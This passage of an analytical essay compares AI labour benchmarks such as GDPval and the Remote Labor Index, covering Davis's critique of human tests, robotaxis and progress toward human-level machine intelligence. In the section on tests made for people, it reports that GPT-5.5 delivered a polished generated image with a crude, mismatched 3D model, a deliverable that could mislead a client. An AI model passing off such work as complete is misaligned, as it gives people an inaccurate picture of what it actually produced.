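Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, selected 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of US GDP. In each sector they picked the five "predominantly digital" occupations with the highest total pay (four in retail). They used GPT-4o to label each O\*NET task as digital or not, then weighted the tasks by relevance, importance and frequency. An occupation counted as predominantly digital if digital tasks made up at least 60 per cent of the weighted total. The selection includes software developers, lawyers and accountants, but also registered nurses, police supervisors and recreation workers, whose jobs include a lot of work that can't be done on a computer.

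Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. Each task has a request, usually with reference files, and the product the expert made in response. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) gives examples, such as preparing a price quote for a medical equipment manufacturer and compiling a report on an insurance claim for a private investigation firm. There are 1,320 tasks, and experts graded the models on 220 of them, five for each occupation.

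A grader from the relevant occupation saw the request and two or more unlabelled deliverables and ranked them, which took over an hour on average. OpenAI ran each model three times on every task and had three graders judge each result, for nearly 2,000 comparisons per model. The grading was not perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Two human graders agreed only about 71 per cent of the time, so a single verdict is weak evidence, but the averages are more reliable.

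At launch the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which won or tied 47.6 per cent of its comparisons with the experts. Patwardhan and colleagues give win rates of 39.0 per cent for GPT-5 and 12.5 per cent for the older GPT-4o. They also write that models matched or beat the experts in "just over half the tasks", which does not fit the figure for Claude Opus 4.1. OpenAI was testing its own models alongside its competitors', so it is some reassurance that a competitor came first.

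By February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham, the top score on OpenAI's evaluation was 74 per cent, for GPT-5.2 Pro. That was made up of 60 per cent wins and 14 per cent ties. A score of 50 per cent is not quite parity on this measure, because ties count in the model's favour. If a share $t$ of comparisons are ties and the model and the expert are equally good, the model's wins and ties add up to

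$$\frac{1-t}{2} + t = \frac{1+t}{2}.$$

Graders judged 14 per cent of the comparisons to be ties, so a model equal to the experts would win or tie 57 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2 Pro scored well above that, since graders preferred its work more than twice as often as they preferred the expert's.

Newer models have probably improved on this, but other published results are hard to compare with it. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, ran GPT-6 Astra on GDPval tasks and found that it needed 24 turns per task, compared with 60 for Claude Fable 5.1. In the version of the test that the company was using in February, an AI judge compared models only with one another, not with professionals. OpenAI describes Astra as a leader in professional work, which also ranks it against other models.

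### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, sampled the freelance market instead of a list of occupations. They bought finished work from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and added a smaller number of projects from elsewhere. After screening, they kept 240 projects, each with a written brief, the input files and a professional's deliverable. The projects took people an average of 28.9 hours, though half took less than 11.5. One project was to replace the stone in a 3D model of an engagement ring and render the result in two kinds of gold. Another was to animate a 60-second advertisement for a tree-care company.

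Human evaluators compare the AI's deliverable with the professional's. The AI's deliverable passes if it satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's and "a reasonable client" would accept it as the commissioned work. Three evaluators judge each project, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Evaluators spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each deliverable, which seems short for work that took days, but they agreed 94.4 per cent of the time, and many failures were obvious. Some agents produced eight seconds of video when the brief required eight minutes, and in some sets of architectural images the house changed from one view to the next.

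At launch, the AI agent Manus had the highest automation rate, 2.5 per cent. In 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5. The center developed the index with Scale AI, whose staff run the human evaluations. In July 2026 Fable 5 still led the public ranking, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, which did not yet include GPT-6 Astra. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives a slightly higher figure for Fable 5, 16.1 per cent.

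Better test conditions explain part of the increase, but not all of it. The first agents had an hour and a budget of $30 for each project. The 2026 agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI that criticised each draft until it approved the work or the budget ran out. Their budget was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. However, Opus 4.5 also had more time and software than the first agents and still scored under 4 per cent. Opus 4.8 had most of the same advantages as Fable 5 but completed about half as many projects.

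### Why the scores differ

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 220 graded tasks from 44 occupations | 240 projects, from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and some outside them |
| Average time for a person | About 7 hours | 28.9 hours |
| What counts as success | Graders prefer the result to an expert's, or call it a tie | The result satisfies the brief as well as a professional's, and a client would accept it |
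| Best score at launch | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
| Later score in 2026 | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, February) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, July) |

GPT-5.2 scored 71 per cent on GDPval and 2.5 per cent on the Remote Labor Index. The two tests used different reasoning settings, but the gap is far too large for that to be the main cause. GPT-5 has a similar gap, with scores of 39.0 and 1.7 per cent.

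The grading rules differ, though not in a way that explains the gap. A deliverable can lose a GDPval comparison and still be perfectly usable. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts look again at a sample of GPT-5's losing work. These experts rated roughly 29 per cent of it bad or catastrophic, and in 23 per cent of cases they thought GPT-5's version was actually the better one. Most of the rest was "acceptable but subpar". If GPT-5 lost 61 per cent of its comparisons, the share of all its work that was unfit for use was about

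$$0.61 \times 0.29 \approx 0.18.$$

Clients might therefore have accepted about 82 per cent of GPT-5's work on GDPval, twice its win rate. The Remote Labor Index is a little stricter, because it also requires the model's work to satisfy the brief as well as the professional's did. A rule based on acceptance should still tend to raise a model's score, but GPT-5 scored far lower on the Remote Labor Index.

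Whole projects are harder than single deliverables because one bad part can make the whole project unacceptable. If a project had six parts and a model did each acceptably 74 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it would get all six right only 16 per cent of the time. This could account for much of the difference, but it suggests that models should fail more often on long projects than on short ones. Success rates fall as tasks get longer on GDPval, but the Center for AI Safety found no such fall on the Remote Labor Index, perhaps because a model can write a large program in minutes and still be unable to transcribe a short piece of music.

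The kind of work probably matters most. GDPval consists largely of research and writing, and the results are usually text or office files. The Remote Labor Index leans towards video, 3D models and design, partly because evaluators had to be able to judge the results by looking or listening. To do this work, a model has to operate unfamiliar software and spot flaws in what it has made. The agents that Mazeika and colleagues tested did best at audio editing, image generation, report writing and web-based charts. It is therefore hard to predict how well a model would do an architect's or animator's work from a high GDPval score, or an accountant's from a low Remote Labor Index score.

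### From sampled tasks to whole professions

A model that could do everything in all 44 of GDPval's occupations would cover about 5 per cent of the 831 occupations on the list from which OpenAI chose them. Counted by title, that is still far short of "most human professions".

The share is larger when counted by workers, but still not a majority. Patwardhan and colleagues give only the total pay of the 44 occupations, about $3 trillion a year. To employ half of the roughly 155 million workers in the US employment survey, these occupations would need an average pay below $39,000, which is not credible for a group that includes nurses, lawyers, software developers and general managers. If the average is between $75,000 and $100,000, they employ 30 to 40 million people, or about 19 to 26 per cent of the total. A model that could do all of these jobs could presumably do many other desk jobs too,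 but GDPval does not test them.

The Remote Labor Index does not allow even this rough estimate, because Upwork's categories are types of project, not occupations. Its results also differ depending on whether one counts projects or money. When the index launched, Manus completed 2.5 per cent of the projects, but these were mostly cheap ones and made up only 1.2 per cent of the total value ($1,720 of $143,991).

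Both tests also leave out large parts of each job. GDPval's graded tasks correspond to 208 of the 1,470 tasks that O\*NET lists for the occupations, about 14 per cent. GDPval includes no physical work, no conversations with other people, and nothing that depends on a company's own software or on unwritten knowledge, so its tasks for nurses are mainly paperwork. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that involve working in a team or dealing with the client, such as project management and tutoring. It also excludes work that people can judge only after a long wait, such as improving a website's search ranking.

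A less obvious omission is the work of finding out what needs doing, since both tests give the model the instructions and every necessary file at the start. OpenAI checked how much this helps by cutting GDPval's requests to 42 per cent of their original length, leaving out details such as where in the files to find the data. GPT-5 did worse, and had particular trouble working out the context. APEX-Agents, a test built by the company Mercor from the work of investment bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers, mixes the relevant files with irrelevant ones. The best score on it in February 2026 was 30 per cent, partly because the task writers had revised the tasks to make them harder for models.

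People also have to check the results. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate how much time a professional would save by trying the model once and redoing the task whenever the result was not good enough. If $H$ is the time the task takes a person, $M$ the model's time, $R$ the time to review its work and $w$ its win rate, the expected time is

$$T = M + R + (1-w)H.$$

The expert's time $H$ averaged 404 minutes and the review time $R$ averaged 109. GPT-5 took less than five minutes, about 90 times faster than the expert. But with a win rate of 39 per cent, the professional would still need about 360 minutes, a saving of 11 per cent. If the model's speed and the review time stayed the same, a win rate of 74 per cent would cut the total to about 219 minutes. That would be a large gain in productivity, but a person would still do much of the job.

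GDPval is more demanding than Müller and Bostrom's definition in one respect, because it compares models with experts who are probably better than typical practitioners. The experts needed a record of promotion and professional recognition, and OpenAI accepted fewer than one in ten applicants. A model that narrowly loses to them may therefore already match the typical lawyer or accountant on the same task. The Remote Labor Index compares each AI's work with a single piece of paid work by an experienced freelancer. Another equally good freelancer would presumably fail to match that work sometimes, so human performance on the test may be somewhat below 100 per cent.

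Brand and Burnham conclude that even very high scores would not mean that AI could replace whole digital professions. They expect workers to spend less time doing tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers have begun to do. Their conclusion seems right for the current tests, which measure how well models do tasks that a person has already separated from the rest of a job.

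### Davis on tests made for people

A person who has done five of an accountant's tasks well can usually do the rest, so an employer could reasonably hire them. Davis, in *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence*, argues that nobody can similarly infer that an AI can do the rest, because it may lack abilities that designers of human tests take for granted.

Davis wrote his chapter for the OECD when GPT-3 was new, and some of his examples are now out of date. He observed that a program able to translate into French could not answer a question in French, but today's general models can do both. His Go example still applies to many narrow systems. A strong human player could adapt to a board of 20 by 20 lines instead of 19 by 19, but a champion program built for 361 positions could not play on the larger board.

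GDPval and the Remote Labor Index avoid some of the problem because they use real work products instead of exam questions. But a product that looks good can still mislead. One freelance project required a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and a photorealistic image of it. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive image, and delivered it with a crude 3D model that did not match. If a human designer had sent the image, the client could have assumed that it was rendered from a proper model. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge instead of people, the judge put GPT-5.5's automation rate at 17.9 per cent, almost three times the human evaluators' figure.

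Davis also warns of rare but grotesque errors that a short test may not reveal. In GDPval's second review of the work on which GPT-5 lost, experts rated about 3 per cent catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. If GPT-5 lost 61 per cent of the time, that is nearly 2 per cent of all the work it produced. A worker who did one such task every working day and made catastrophic mistakes at that rate would make four or five a year. Later models may do better, but an average score would not show whether they make fewer of these mistakes.

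Davis recommends testing AI on a well-defined task in a particular workplace, with flawed data and unusual cases, and looking for strengths and weaknesses instead of a single score. Such tests would be more reliable, but covering "most human professions" would take a very large number of them. He also doubts that matching human abilities is a good guide to what happens to jobs. Word processors largely displaced typists, though they could not feed paper into a machine or give an opinion on a letter. A system can therefore replace the people in an occupation without being able to do everything they did.

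### Robotaxis and the profession of driver

Robotaxis, which carry passengers without a driver, are the clearest current example of a purpose-built system doing most of an occupation's work. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that autonomous vehicles have reached "mass-scale deployment with promising early safety records". It calls them a notable exception among robots, which otherwise still struggle in unstructured environments.

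"Promising" is a sensible word because road deaths are rare, so measuring their rate takes a great deal of driving. If a fleet has driven $n$ miles without a death, statisticians can be 95 per cent confident only that its death rate is below about $3/n$ per mile. Suppose that human drivers on the same roads caused one death in every 100 million miles. The fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was lower. Minor crashes are more common, so evidence about them accumulates much faster.

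The comparison also depends on which humans a robotaxi has to match. The average for all drivers includes drunk and inexperienced people, and a professional taxi driver may be safer than that average. Müller and Bostrom's "typical human" could mean either the average driver or the professional.

Whether a robotaxi carries out a profession depends first on how the list of occupations divides the work. The US classification has separate entries for taxi drivers, for shuttle drivers and chauffeurs, and for school bus drivers, and a robotaxi is a candidate only for the first. Taxi drivers also lift luggage, help passengers who have difficulty walking, clean the car and deal with people who fall ill. A robotaxi company can give some of this work to depot staff and leave the rest to passengers. On a strict reading, the car does only part of the occupation, but as with word processors and typists,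 the company no longer needs anyone in the driver's job.

Location is a more serious limit. Companies run robotaxis only in areas they have chosen and where regulators allow it, so a car that works well in one city cannot simply take fares in another. Human taxi drivers are often licensed for only one city too, and a forecaster could argue that a robotaxi does the same job within a similar boundary. But a driver who moves to a new city can learn its streets in a few weeks without help from engineers. If the profession means taxi driving wherever people do it, robotaxis can so far do the work of only some taxi drivers.

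If a forecaster accepts that robotaxis do the work of taxi drivers, then under the collective reading, taxi driving counts as one profession that AI can do. Robotaxis would count under the common-base reading only if their driving software had been adapted from the same trained model as the systems for other professions. They don't count under the single-system reading, because their driving software cannot also do a paralegal's work.

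### Progress towards HLMI on each reading

The GDPval results bear most directly on the single-system reading. OpenAI gave the same trained model the paperwork of a nurse, a lawyer and an engineer, without retraining it between tasks. The first agents tested on the Remote Labor Index had more tools, including separate models for generating images, speech and video. If one of those models supplied the main skill a project required, success on that project is evidence that a collection of systems can do the work, not that a single system can.

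General models also seem to be improving at many kinds of work at once. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers judge AI performance on over 6,000 tasks derived from O\*NET, collecting more than 60,000 evaluations. They found that progress was mostly continuous and broad, with little sign of sudden jumps in narrow groups of tasks. If that continues, general models will approach competence in many text-based occupations at about the same time, and developers will have less reason to build a separate narrow system for each. For this kind of work, AI could then satisfy the collective and single-system readings within a short time of each other. However, the study included only text tasks that a language model could attempt.

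On this evidence, general models can do a substantial share of the written and analytical tasks in dozens of occupations at about the level of an expert, if a person defines each task and checks the result. They can also complete a small but growing share of freelance projects from start to finish. Neither test shows a model doing all the work of any occupation. Robotaxis come closer to that, but only for one occupation and in certain places.

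These results therefore do not show that HLMI has been achieved on any of the three readings, and the largest shortfall is in physical work. Of the ten largest US occupations, GDPval includes only nurses, general managers and customer service representatives. It has no tasks from care aides, shelf stockers or the other large manual occupations, and the Remote Labor Index also excludes most of their work. The general models in these tests have no bodies to do such jobs, and robots for homes, shops and kitchens have not yet been as successful as robotaxis.
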